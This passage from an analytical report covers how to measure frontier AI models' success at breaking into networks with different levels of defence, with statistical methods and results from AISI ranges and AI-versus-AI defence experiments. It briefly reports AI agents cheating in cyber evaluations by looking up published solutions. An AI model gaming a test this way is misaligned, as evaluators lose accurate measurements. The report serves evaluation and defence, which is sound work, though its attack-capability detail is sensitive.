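The Frontier Model Forum found "limited consensus on what constitutes a security 'best practice'", and suggested that the industry may need to agree on what "state of the art" security means. The finding comes from discussions among experts at the member companies, the same people who write the thresholds. Journalists also have trouble with the labels. Mathur calls the Zero Energy network "weakly defended" near the start of his article, but later reports AISI's view that it was hardened. A published list of controls would let readers judge a network's defenses for themselves.

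Meta has changed its wording since the Forum's report. The older threshold was the automated compromise of a "best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment", with "fully patched, MFA-protected" as the example (MFA is multi-factor authentication, which adds a second login step). Although Meta called this best practice, those two controls belong to the baseline tier. The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* refers instead to an environment whose security practices are "typical for that class of environment". The attack must also cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, and require much less money or time than it would without frontier AI.

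The new wording is closer to the question of harm because it refers to defences that organisations actually have. But it also means the threshold changes as those defences change. A model that can break into a hospital with outdated scanners may meet the threshold while most hospitals run them, but may no longer meet it once the hospitals replace them. Meta would need a survey to know what is typical in each class.

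Meta names a second, higher level in its list of abilities that could make such an attack possible, which includes running intrusions in "hardened enterprise scale environments without triggering detections". This covers both sides of the grid, hardening and detection, but not response.

OpenAI's thresholds may change too. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to address new laws, saying that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. In August, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was coming. On 17 November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still included evaluations for the Critical threshold. Anyone who matches a test result to one of these thresholds should give the date of the threshold's wording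 and list the controls on the test network.

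## Estimating a success rate for each tier

With a list of controls for each tier, a tester can build networks to match and run a model against them. The result is a handful of wins and losses, which the tester has to turn into a probability. Written out in full, the tier success rate is:

p(m, t, b, s) = the probability that model m, with budget b and starting position s, reaches its objective against an organisation picked at random from tier t

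The scaffold counts as part of the model. The objective has to stay the same in every tier, because stealing one file is easier than taking control of a whole network.

The success rate depends on the budget, and AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power also changes how fast the best models appear to improve. Testers don't need new runs for every budget. If each run can use up to 100 million tokens, and the log records when the agent reached its objective, they can count how many runs had succeeded by 10 million tokens, by 30 million and so on. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) took a similar approach to five long runs on AISI's simulated corporate network, treating each milestone the agent passed as a result at that point in the run. This method assumes that an agent with a smaller budget would have started the same way, but an agent told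 it has little time may take more risks.

To draw the success curve, the tester puts the four tiers along the horizontal axis, from unmanaged to actively defended, and plots each tier's success rate with a vertical bar for the uncertainty. Each combination of model, budget and starting position has its own curve. In the invented example, the curves of models A and B cross at the baseline tier, where each succeeds half the time. The tiers have an order but no measured distance between them, so the steepness of the line from one tier to the next means little. The tester leaves a gap in the line for any untested tier.

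### How much ten runs can show

If an agent succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, the obvious estimate is 30%, but a model with a true rate of 15% or 50% could easily get the same result. The exact binomial interval (or Clopper–Pearson interval) gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For k successes in n independent runs, the 95% limits are:

- lower limit: the rate at which k or more successes would happen 2.5% of the time
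- upper limit: the rate at which k or fewer successes would happen 2.5% of the time

For 3 successes in 10, a computer finds limits of about 7% and 65%.

The limits are simple to calculate when every run has the same outcome. A model with success rate p succeeds in 12 out of 12 runs with probability p^12. Setting p^12 = 0.025 gives p = 0.025^(1/12), so the lower limit is about 74%. For 0 successes in 10 runs, setting (1 − p)^10 = 0.025 gives an upper limit of about 31%.

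Ten failures in a row are therefore compatible with a model that gets in almost a third of the time. The invented model B, which beats active defenders 5% of the time, would fail all ten runs about 60% of the time and look the same as model A. To bring the upper limit down to 5%, a tester would need 72 failures in a row. Those runs would cost about $31,000 at $429 each, the median cost of a GPT-6 Astra success on Zero Energy. Failed runs may cost more because the agent keeps going until its budget runs out.

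Testers also have to decide which runs to count. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 11 runs that finished, and Mathur reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. The lower limit on the success rate is about 72% for 11 out of 11, and about 62% if the twelfth run counts as a failure. Leaving that run out is reasonable if the fault had nothing to do with the attack. But slower attacks are more likely to be interrupted by a fault, so dropping many crashed runs can make a model look more successful than it is. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, lost 8 of 10 runs with Claude Opus 4.5 on one practice network to dropped connections and software errors.

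A recorded success may also be invalid because the agent cheated, so someone has to read the logs before counting it. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. On the same practice network, a team of agents running Claude Opus 4.6 collected 19 of 27 flags, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues accepted only 14 because the agents had looked up published solutions.

### More runs or more networks

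The exact interval covers only chance variation between repeated runs on the same network. Winning all 12 runs on Zero Energy is good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra would keep beating it, but much weaker evidence about hardened organisations in general, which have different software, layouts and mistakes.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* draws the same distinction for question-and-answer tests. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in the test, and generalised accuracy is its performance on the wider set of similar questions. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalised accuracy. Likewise, we can know that one model is reliably better on a particular range without knowing whether it is better against the tier.

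Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give a formula that separates the two sources of uncertainty. If a tester draws M networks at random from a tier and runs the model N times on each, then:

variance of the estimated tier rate = (between + within / N) / M

Here "between" is the variance of the true success rates from one network to another. "Within" is the variance of a single run's outcome, which is r × (1 − r) for a network with success rate r, averaged over the networks. Extra runs on the same networks shrink only the "within" part, while extra networks shrink both.

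In the invented baseline tier, model A succeeds 40% of the time against four fifths of the organisations and 90% of the time against the rest. The variance between networks is 0.04, and the average variance within them is (0.8 × 0.24) + (0.2 × 0.09) = 0.21. The standard error, the typical size of the estimate's error, depends on how the tester spreads the runs across networks.

| Networks | Runs on each | Total runs | Standard error |
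|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.17 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 0.14 |

One run on each of 12 networks gives a better estimate of a tier's success rate than 100 runs on one network. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) similarly recommends that coding tests start with two or three runs per problem, check whether more repetition would help, and spend the remaining budget on more problems.

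But networks cost much more to add than coding problems. A cheaper option is to make several versions of one network with different layouts, software and passwords. Versions by the same builder will probably resemble each other more than real organisations do, so the tester would underestimate the variation between networks. Milletarì and Kundu also warn that their formula treats the tasks as independent draws from a population, and that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative selection of tasks.

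A common mistake is to pool runs from several networks as if they were all independent, which can make the estimate look more precise than it is. Suppose a model succeeds in all 12 runs on each of two hardened networks and in none of 12 runs on a third. Pooling gives 24 successes in 36 runs and an exact interval of about 49% to 81%. But each network gave the same result every time, so the repeated runs added almost no information about the success rate across hardened networks. Counting each network once gives 2 successes out of 3 and an exact interval of about 9% to 99%.

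A hierarchical model estimates both kinds of variation from the same data. One simple version is the beta-binomial model, which *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) describes for repeated tests of a single AI system. In this model, each network has its own success rate, drawn from a distribution shared by the whole tier, and each run on a network succeeds independently at that network's rate. The analyst fits the shared distribution to the observed successes and failures and uses its average as the estimate of the tier success rate.

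The statistical model also pulls each network's estimate towards the tier average, most strongly for networks with few runs. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes this as partial pooling. Suppose the tier average is 50% and the shared distribution counts for as much as four runs, two successful and two failed. A network that the AI beat in 3 out of 3 runs then gets an estimate of 5/7, or 71%. One that it beat in 30 out of 30 gets 32/34, or 94%. With only two or three networks, the data can't show much about how widely the rates vary, so the estimates depend heavily on the analyst's starting assumption about that variation, which the analyst should publish.

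The variation also matters to defenders, because two tiers with the same success rate can differ in how many networks repeated attacks would breach. Suppose the rate is 50%. If each attack has a 50% chance of breaching any network in the tier, ten independent attacks on each network would breach 99.9% of them. If half the networks are always breached and the rest never are, ten attacks on each would breach only 50%.

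### Separate ranges, or one range with switches

The easiest way to fill the four tiers is to use an existing range for each, but those ranges will differ in more than their defences. A model might do worse on the hardened range because the network has more machines, the route to the goal is longer, or the agent started further away. A setup error can also make a hardened tier too easy. The one in Zero Energy was a router fault that, according to Help Net Security, let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. A similar fault in a hardened tier would make the success curve look flatter than it should.

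The alternative is to build one network and change only its defences. The tester starts with the actively defended version and saves a copy. Removing the response team gives the hardened version. Then removing the segmentation and the protected administrator accounts gives the baseline version, and undoing the updates, second login factor and endpoint protection gives the unmanaged one. The machines, starting position and objective stay the same, so a change in the success rate larger than chance would explain must come from the defences. The tester can also build combinations outside the four tiers, such as the hospital with old scanners and a good security team.

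Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used a simple version of this design, running Claude Opus 4.6 against the same networks with and without an AI defender. On one simulated company network, the attacker won either way, but it took 4 hours 11 minutes without the defender and 12 hours 9 minutes with it. The attacker took over 11 machines without the defender and 6 with it.

This apparently large effect comes from only one session with that defender, and the 11 machines came from the better of two sessions without one. The other undefended session also ended with 6 machines, after some workstations crashed. The defender had a 30-minute head start and both changed passwords and responded to the attack, so the comparison can't separate hardening from response. Some of the authors work for the company that supplied the network.

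Another of their tests shows why testers should check that a defended network still works. On a network of 30 machines, the AI defenders kept the attacker out completely by blocking traffic so strictly that every server became unreachable. A real company that did this would also shut out its customers. Testers can avoid rewarding this kind of defence by having simulated staff send email and use the website throughout the test.

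The switched design has a weakness too, because organisations in different tiers have different networks. Removing the defences from a bank's network gives a poor estimate of a village sports club's risk, since the club doesn't own 30 servers. A compromise is to build two networks that overlap in one tier. The tester could build a small office in unmanaged and baseline versions, and a company network in baseline, hardened and actively defended versions. If the model does about equally well against both baseline versions, the size of the network probably matters little. If it doesn't, the two networks need separate curves.

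### Fitting a curve across the tiers

With few runs in each tier, an analyst may want to fit one smooth curve to all of them. The usual choice for probabilities is the logistic curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − (c × d)

Here d is the tier's position, from 0 for unmanaged to 3 for actively defended. The analyst estimates a and c from the test results. The odds of success are p / (1 − p), and each step up the tiers divides the odds by the same number.

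The invented model A's success rates in the three weakest tiers (0.90, 0.50 and 0.10) fit this curve perfectly. Its odds of success are 9 to 1 in the unmanaged tier, 1 to 1 in the baseline tier and 1 to 9 in the hardened tier, so each step divides the odds by nine. Another step would give odds of 1 to 81, or an estimated success rate of about 1.2% against active defenders, without a test in that tier. The curve also gives narrower intervals in the tested tiers, because all the runs go into estimating just two numbers.

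Fitting a straight line through the log-odds assumes that every step between tiers has the same effect. For model B, a line through the lowest three tiers predicts a success rate of about 12% against active defenders, more than double its invented true rate of 5%. Estimates from real results could be just as far off. The last step adds people or systems that respond, and there's no reason for this to divide the odds by the same number as an extra layer of hardening.

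A weaker assumption is that the success rate never rises as the defences get stronger. Under it, model A's rate against active defenders can't exceed its hardened rate of 0.10, even if nobody has tested it against them. The assumption also helps when results are out of order by chance. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs against a baseline network and 4 of 10 against a hardened one, the analyst can pool the runs and estimate 7/20, or 35%, for both.

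Even the weaker assumption can fail, because security tools sometimes give attackers a new way in. In the company network that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested, the AI defender changed the administrators' passwords but left the monitoring system with its factory login. The attacker used that login to read one of the new passwords in the system's records. An organisation without monitoring wouldn't have had those records. The order of the tiers can also differ between models, as it did for the hospital and the manufacturer in the earlier example. An analyst should therefore publish the separate results alongside any fitted curve, so that readers can see where the curve doesn't match them.

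### Difficult tasks and strong defenders

Some published results look like success curves across defender tiers but measure success by challenge difficulty. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges in four grades. It solved both "Strawman" challenges, 6 of the 8 Easy ones, 4 of the 28 Medium ones and none of the 12 Hard ones. The model is now far behind the best, but the format is still in use. The Decoder describes an AISI suite of 95 puzzles, also in four levels, on which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 99% at practitioner level and 71.4% at expert level.

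These grades describe how difficult a task is, not how well an organisation defends itself. A puzzle can be hard because it involves obscure cryptography, even though nobody is defending anything. A well-defended bank can be easy to enter if an administrator reused a stolen password. Difficulty also depends on who attempts the task. NIST analysed the results of 22 language models on a science test and found only a weak relationship between the question writers' difficulty labels and how hard the questions were for the models. A defender tier has a firmer basis, because an auditor can check whether a network has a given control before any model attacks it.

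The DeepMind results also show how much the success rate depends on how testers count attempts. Gemini solved 12 of the 50 challenges (24%) at least once, but succeeded in only 209 of 1,270 attempts (16%). The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can retry freely against an unmanaged network. Against active defenders, an attacker may get only one attempt before someone blocks access. The success rate for each tier should therefore be per attempt, and testers can report success over several attempts separately.

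### Time, cost and alarms

When a model succeeds in every finished run, as both Astra models did on Zero Energy, the completion rate can't show whether it needs an hour or a week. The median time to success can, but it is easy to misread because it leaves out failed runs. A model that succeeds quickly in a tenth of its runs and fails the rest would look very fast. It is better to report the share of all runs that had succeeded after one hour, five hours, 15 hours and so on. A company that can usually isolate an intruder within five hours can then look up the share of runs that succeeded in that time.

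Cost can change which model looks more dangerous. If runs are independent, the expected cost of one success is the average cost of a run divided by the success rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model costs $50 a run and succeeds 10% of the time, while another costs $400 a run and succeeds 50% of the time. The first costs $500 per success and the second $800, so a criminal attacking unmonitored networks would get more break-ins for the money from the first. Against a monitored network, however, its average of nine failures per success would give defenders plenty of chances to notice. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, recommend reporting the total runtime and cost of every run and tracking progress during the run.

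Undetected success is the share of runs in which the agent reaches its objective before any alarm goes off. It can be far lower than the completion rate, and testers can measure it without hiring a security team if they record the alarms. Suppose an agent reaches its objective in 6 of 10 runs on a hardened network, but in 5 of those 6 an alarm went off more than an hour before the end. A team that always stopped intruders within an hour of an alarm would have prevented those five successes, leaving a success rate of about 10%.

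This gives an easy first estimate of the actively defended rate, but it could be too high or too low. Real teams miss some alarms and dismiss others as false. An agent that faces no penalty for setting off alarms also has little reason to avoid them, and might set off fewer if it were told that defenders were monitoring the alarms.

### What to publish for each tier

In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* said that consistent practices for AI evaluations were only beginning to emerge. A table of tier success rates needs at least the following for every tier:

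- the version of the model, the scaffold, the date of the test and whether the model's safeguards were on (in the Zero Energy test they were off)
- the controls on the network, the date of its latest updates and any normal protection that was missing, such as the Windows credential protection that AISI turned off for technical reasons
- the number of networks, their size and how they differ from real ones, for example in having no cloud services
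- the starting position, the objective, and the limits on tokens and time
- the number of runs started, left out and won, with the reason for every run left out
- the 95% interval, and whether it applies to one network or to the whole tier
- the time and cost of the runs, and how many successes came before any alarm
- for the actively defended tier, the size, tools and working hours of the defending team, and whether it had a head start

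The main columns for the invented model A might look like this, with the other details in notes below the table.

| Defender tier | Networks | Wins / runs | 95% interval for that network | Won within 5 hours | Won before any alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmanaged | 1 | 9 / 10 | 55% to 99.7% | 8 / 10 | no alarms installed |
| Baseline | 1 | 5 / 10 | 19% to 81% | 2 / 10 | 2 / 10 |
| Hardened | 1 | 1 / 10 | 0.3% to 45% | 0 / 10 | 0 / 10 |
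| Actively defended | 0 | untested | untested | untested | untested |

The "untested" row should stay in the table, because a reader who sees only three tiers may forget that the fourth exists. Writing 0% there would be worse than leaving the row out, since it would look like a test result. A result of "0 / 10" would put an upper limit of 31% on the success rate, but an untested tier has no upper limit without an assumption. Analysts who need a number for it can add one in a separate column headed "assumed" and give their reason. For model A, they could write "0 to 0.10, assuming that active defenders do at least as well as hardened ones". The 0.10 is an estimate from only ten runs, so a cautious analyst would use the hardened tier's upper limit of 45% instead.

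## Test results at each level of defence

The public evidence is not nearly enough to fill a table like that one. It comes from tests by different organisations, which used different networks, models and definitions of success. When the results are sorted by the controls on each network, rather than by what its builders called it, most fall in the unmanaged and hardened tiers.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

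AISI's simulated corporate network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps to take over. In April 2026 AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours for the whole attack, up from 14 in its earlier paper. The network has no defensive tools and nobody monitoring it. It belongs in the unmanaged tier, because even a baseline organisation runs endpoint protection.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, reaching all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs with up to 100 million tokens per run. It averaged 22 steps across all ten runs, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

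AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a version of the same model saved later in its development), which completed the range in 6 of 10 runs, up from 3 of 10 for the older checkpoint. This rise alone is limited evidence of progress because the 95% intervals overlap, at about 7% to 65% for the older checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the newer one. The improvement is more convincing because the newer checkpoint also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, which the older checkpoint hadn't been able to do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first range in 3 of 10 runs.

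The Cooling Tower range focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The older checkpoint got stuck in the office systems, so AISI warned that its failure didn't necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial ones. A single pass or fail for the whole range would not have shown where the checkpoint got stuck.

AISI describes both ranges as small, undefended company networks to which the attacker already has access. They are a poor match for the village sports club. The club has a laptop and a router, so an attacker would need far fewer than 32 steps, which makes the attack easier. But the attacker would also have to get in first, a difficulty that The Last Ones does not include.

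Results within the unmanaged tier vary a lot, even for one model. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its long runs on The Last Ones. But when Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran it for an hour on each of eight other practice networks, it captured every flag on four of them. One of those four had default database passwords and a flaw that had been public since 2017. On the larger networks, it captured only some of the flags. A single "unmanaged" rate for Claude Opus 4.6 could therefore be close to 0% or close to 100%, depending on which network the tester built.

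Patching alone doesn't make an organisation safe either. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.6 took over 11 of the 13 machines it found on a simulated technology company's network by using default and reused passwords and ordinary administrative tools, without exploiting any software flaws. A survey covering only updates would have put that company in too high a tier.

### Zero Energy

AISI built Zero Energy with the US security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped to review its security design. Help Net Security lists the network's main protections: separate account management systems for the corporate, management and research divisions, a dedicated machine for administrators' privileged work, and endpoint protection that runs automatically. Zero Energy fits the hardened tier well because it has these protections but no response team.

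AISI published results for three OpenAI models on 1 December 2026. The run counts below come from Mathur, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security.

| Model | Runs won | Median time of a successful run | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed (a twelfth was cut short) | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

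These are the strongest results at this level of defence. All three models faced the same network, and the oldest one's failures show that the task wasn't trivial. AISI hadn't planted a route, so the models had to find one the builders didn't know about. AISI watched them form hypotheses, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools. It had not seen this kind of behaviour on any of its earlier ranges.

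The run times are a rough guide to what a response team would have changed. According to Engadget, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, so a team that noticed the intruder and shut it out within five hours would have stopped all 12 runs. A company without weekend cover would have done much worse. If the attack began at six on a Friday evening, a median GPT-6.2 Astra run would finish at about half past nine on Saturday morning, and a median GPT-6 Astra run around lunchtime on Sunday.

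### How each caveat affects the Zero Energy result

AISI's report lists many caveats. Some mean the success rate is probably too high for a real hardened company, and others mean it is probably too low.

| Condition in the test | Likely effect on the success rate |
|---|---|
| The models' cyber safeguards were off | Higher than for the public versions |
| Nobody responded to alarms | None for the hardened tier, but too high for the actively defended tier |
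| Some Windows protections, including one for stored login details, were off | Higher |
| The systems had a set of patches from before September 2026 | Higher |
| A router fault gave the models access to internal services from the start | Higher, perhaps by a lot |
| The network had no internet connection | Probably lower |
| The agents had no human help, and better scaffolds and bigger budgets were possible | Lower than a skilled attacker might achieve |
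| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or leftover old systems | Unclear |
| The goal was narrow: to recover one administrator's password record | Unclear |

Most commentators caution that the test had no response team. This doesn't weaken the result for the hardened tier, because hardened organisations have no responders by definition, but it does mean the result can't be applied to a bank with analysts on duty overnight.

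The router fault is more serious. AISI says the models started from "assumed compromise", although they still had no login details. The results therefore measure how often an attacker with a foothold succeeds, and nobody knows how often these models would have gained one. The right label for the row is "hardened, from inside", and "hardened, from outside" is still untested.

The Windows protections were off because they didn't work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. A well-run company would probably have them on. They might have blocked the models or only delayed them. To find out, AISI would have to repeat the runs with the protections working.

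How much the safeguards matter depends on who is attacking. OpenAI can refuse requests to its public models, but not to an open-weight model that someone runs on their own computers. Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects open models with similar cyber abilities during 2027, because AISI's reporting suggests that they lag the best models by four to six months. The success rate with safeguards off is therefore a reasonable forecast of what attackers will be able to do, even if OpenAI blocks those requests today.

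The test network was tidier than a real company's, and the effect of this on the results is hard to judge. Real companies have forgotten accounts and old machines, which give an attacker more openings, but they also have more systems to search. Most also use cloud services to manage logins, which these runs didn't test. AISI notes that a fully on-premises network is unusual today.

AISI thinks the models' abilities "likely exceed" what it has shown. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) describes the models' progress as a reason for all organisations to reconsider risk. Haigh considers it possible that the newest models could break into some UK company networks unaided, but this and NCSC's view are judgements, not measured success rates.

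Irregular's separate evaluation is compatible with the Zero Energy result because the two tested different kinds of target. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", but its FrontierCyber challenges concern real software and hardware products, whereas AISI tested a whole company network. Attackers can break into a network of well-built products by exploiting the way those products are connected. Irregular's finding therefore doesn't lower the hardened rate, and averaging the two would be a mistake.

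### The missing baseline test

None of these ranges represents the dental practice with a competent IT contractor. The Last Ones has too few defences for the baseline tier and Zero Energy has too many.

Analysts can fill part of the gap by assuming that success never rises as defences get stronger. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 wins put the lower limit of its success rate on Zero Energy at about 74%, so its rate should be at least that high against a similar network with only baseline controls, starting from the same inside position. For Claude Mythos Preview, the assumption gives only an upper limit. If the newer checkpoint breaks into an unmanaged network 60% of the time, it should break into a baseline version of that network no more than 60% of the time, and perhaps much less. A direct test could use a small office with patched computers and a second login factor, which is much easier to build than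 Zero Energy's three separate divisions.

### Networks with AI defenders

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues provide most of the public evidence about how AI attackers perform against an active defender. In every defended session, the attacker was Claude Opus 4.6. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model meant to run on a company's own hardware.

On the technology company's network, the attacker beat both defenders. The attack took about 12 hours against Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 4 hours with no defender. Against alias2-mini, the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines in 4 hours 45 minutes, almost the same time as with no defender. alias2-mini detected suspicious connections after about 20 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.6 needed about two hours. Detecting them sooner did not help because alias2-mini changed no passwords and left the monitoring system's default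 logins in place. In the fourth hour, it locked itself out of its machine.

This network had weak hardening and an active responder, so it fits none of the four tiers. It is in the same grid cell as the hospital with old scanners. The two sessions suggest that an AI defender can't always make up for factory-set passwords.

The defenders did better on a second network, which linked a healthcare provider and a government agency and had strong passwords and limits on repeated login attempts. With Claude Opus 4.6 defending, the system raised 4,157 alerts in the first 32 minutes, and the defender shut the attacker out 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the remaining six hours trying to get back in and took over no machines. The defender had used its 30-minute head start to remove malware planted by the scenario's designers and to tighten the firewalls.

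The researchers contrast the zero machines compromised in the defended session with the 16 compromised when nobody defended the network. But the undefended attack took roughly 48 hours over several sessions, while the defended session lasted less than seven hours. The first undefended session lasted 4 hours 10 minutes and compromised only three machines, all firewalls. A comparison over similar periods would therefore show a much smaller effect.

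The session with alias2-mini is stronger evidence for the same point. The defender put its firewall rules on its own computer instead of on the network's firewalls, and it monitored a part of the network that the attacker never reached. The attacker still took over nothing in 4 hours 39 minutes. The researchers credit the network's existing hardening, but that hardening was also in place when the attacker eventually won. The short session or chance probably explains part of the result.

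The researchers told the attacker to be stealthy, but it scanned and guessed passwords so heavily that the defenders easily noticed it. A stealthier attacker might have lasted longer, and the researchers accept that their results probably overestimate how well defenders detect an attack.

Even this network doesn't quite represent the actively defended tier, because a hardened organisation is supposed to protect its administrator accounts. In the undefended sessions, one shared administrator password gave access to six machines. Even if an analyst counted both sessions, two failures in two attempts would be compatible with a success rate as high as 84%.

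The researchers also ran hour-long sessions on two simpler networks, with 6 and 30 machines. The results depended almost entirely on where they put the defender.

| Defence | Flags captured, 6 machines | Flags captured, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender guarding one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A separate defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
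| One defender with control of every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

A defender on only one machine barely helped, because the attacker went in through another machine with the same flaw. Defenders that covered the whole network stopped the attack completely. On the larger network, one of them did so for $1.31, but the defenders there also made every server unreachable, as described earlier.

The paper's summary is more favourable than these figures, stating that defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%. With a defender on a single machine, however, the attacker still captured 60% to 70% of the flags, and against alias2-mini it took over 85% of the technology company's machines. The researchers also credited a defender with protecting 33% of the flags in a session where the attacker captured 20 of 30. The attacker captured the same number with no defence, so the defender's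 contribution, measured against the undefended result, was zero.

In one earlier experiment, the attacker and defender shared a computer, and the attacker found the defender's instructions on it, including the passwords for every machine. Like the router fault in Zero Energy, this gave the attacker an advantage that had nothing to do with the defences under test. The researchers then moved the two to separate computers. Other testers should watch for the same problem.

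### Contests and the university network

Older evidence comes from the 2025 attack-and-defence contests, which set AI agents against each other in simple environments. The contests measured whether the attacker gained initial access, which falls well short of taking over a company. Nobody can repeat them with newer models, because Hack The Box has closed the service that hosted them. The 28.3% rate for initial access therefore applies only to 2025 agents, and it doesn't belong in a table beside results for the Astra models.

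None of the tests covered here set an AI attacker against human analysts trying to stop it, as the actively defended tier requires. In Anthropic's contests, Claude helped defend a network against human attackers. Zero Energy included automated endpoint protection but no human or AI responders. In April, AISI planned future ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response.

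The Stanford-led study of ARTEMIS and ten human professionals came closest to testing against human defenders, since it took place on a working university network of about 8,000 machines. But the university's IT staff monitored the network only for accidents and did not respond to the intrusions.

The study also can't supply a rate for the hardened tier. Its figure of 9 valid findings out of 11 measures accuracy, and it combines findings from university machines with different levels of defence, from neglected servers to closely watched ones.

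In a follow-up study, researchers could learn more from a network like this without hiring anyone. They could save every alarm that an agent triggers and afterwards ask the university's analysts when they would have stepped in, without telling them which alarms came from the test. The answers would give at least an estimate of how far the agent would have got before they stopped it.

### The evidence by tier

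In the table, "won" means the attacker reached the goal of the test. Every attacker except the one on the university network was a single model in its tester's own scaffold.

| Defender tier | Network | Attacker | Won | Who responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmanaged | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | nobody |
| Unmanaged | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | nobody |
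| Unmanaged | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | nobody |
| Unmanaged | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | nobody |
| Unmanaged | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 3 of 10 | nobody |
| Baseline | none | – | untested | – |
| Hardened, from inside | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | nobody |
| Hardened, from inside | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | nobody |
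| Hardened, from inside | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | nobody |
| Hardened, from outside | none | – | untested | – |
| Actively defended | none | – | untested | – |
| Outside the tiers: weak hardening, active response | Technology company | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 of 2 | AI |
| Outside the tiers: partial hardening, active response | Healthcare provider and government agency | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 2 | AI |
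| Outside the tiers: mixed | University | ARTEMIS | no success rate | IT staff, for accidents only |

The "Won" column is not a single success curve. The best result is higher on a hardened network (12 of 12) than on an unmanaged one (6 of 10) because the hardened results come from newer and more capable models, not because hardening helps the attacker. No model in the table has a result in both tiers, so the table can't show how much hardening reduces any model's success.

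It is just as unsafe to treat the difference between the Zero Energy and AI-defended results as the effect of a response team. Claude Opus 4.6 never completed The Last Ones, so its failure against a defended network is weak evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra. The tests also differ in their networks, goals and time limits. An analyst who copied "0 of 2" into the actively defended row for the Astra models would be assuming how those models perform against active defence, which is the most important open question in the table.

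Comparing results from the same network is safer. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same range, and the gap between 11 wins and none is too large to explain by chance. GPT-5.5 and the later Claude Mythos Preview checkpoint also shared a range, but 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 are too close to rank them. The two sessions with different AI defenders on the technology company's network suggest that the defender's skill matters, but one session with each is too few to measure how much.

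The easiest way to improve the table would be to run the Astra models on The Last Ones and publish the results beside their Zero Energy rates. The same models would then have results at two tiers, although the networks would still differ in more than their defences. A better but harder step would be to add a response team to Zero Energy and change nothing else. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 wins could then be compared directly with its results against the team, and the actively defended row would have its first entry.

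## Weighting tiers by number, exposure and consequence

When AISI published the Zero Energy results in December 2026, Peter Haigh of the NCSC thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK enterprise networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly encounters, according to Help Net Security. He didn't say how large the share was, and it can't be calculated from the test results alone. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs against one hardened network, starting from inside it. To estimate the share, an analyst also needs success rates for the other tiers and the number of networks in each tier.

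Haigh's phrase about common security practices describes a mix of defenders without giving figures. So does an earlier NCSC assessment, which predicted a divide between systems that keep pace with AI and "a large proportion that are more vulnerable". A large proportion could mean 30% or 80%. The break-in rate also depends on which organisations the word "enterprise" covers. The invented model B would break into 59% of the organisations in the earlier invented mix, where most are unmanaged. If "enterprise" covers only bigger organisations, split 20%, 40%, 30% and 10% across the tiers, the figure is 42%.

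A share of networks still doesn't measure harm, because attackers may ignore some of those networks, and a break-in at a sports club does much less damage than one at a bank.

### From success rates to expected loss

To estimate harm, an analyst multiplies four quantities within each tier and adds up the results:

expected loss per year = the sum, over the tiers, of organisations × attacks per organisation per year × tier success rate × loss per success

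The next table applies this to model B in a hypothetical country with a million organisations. All the table's figures are invented, and the loss figures replace the rough shares of potential loss used earlier.

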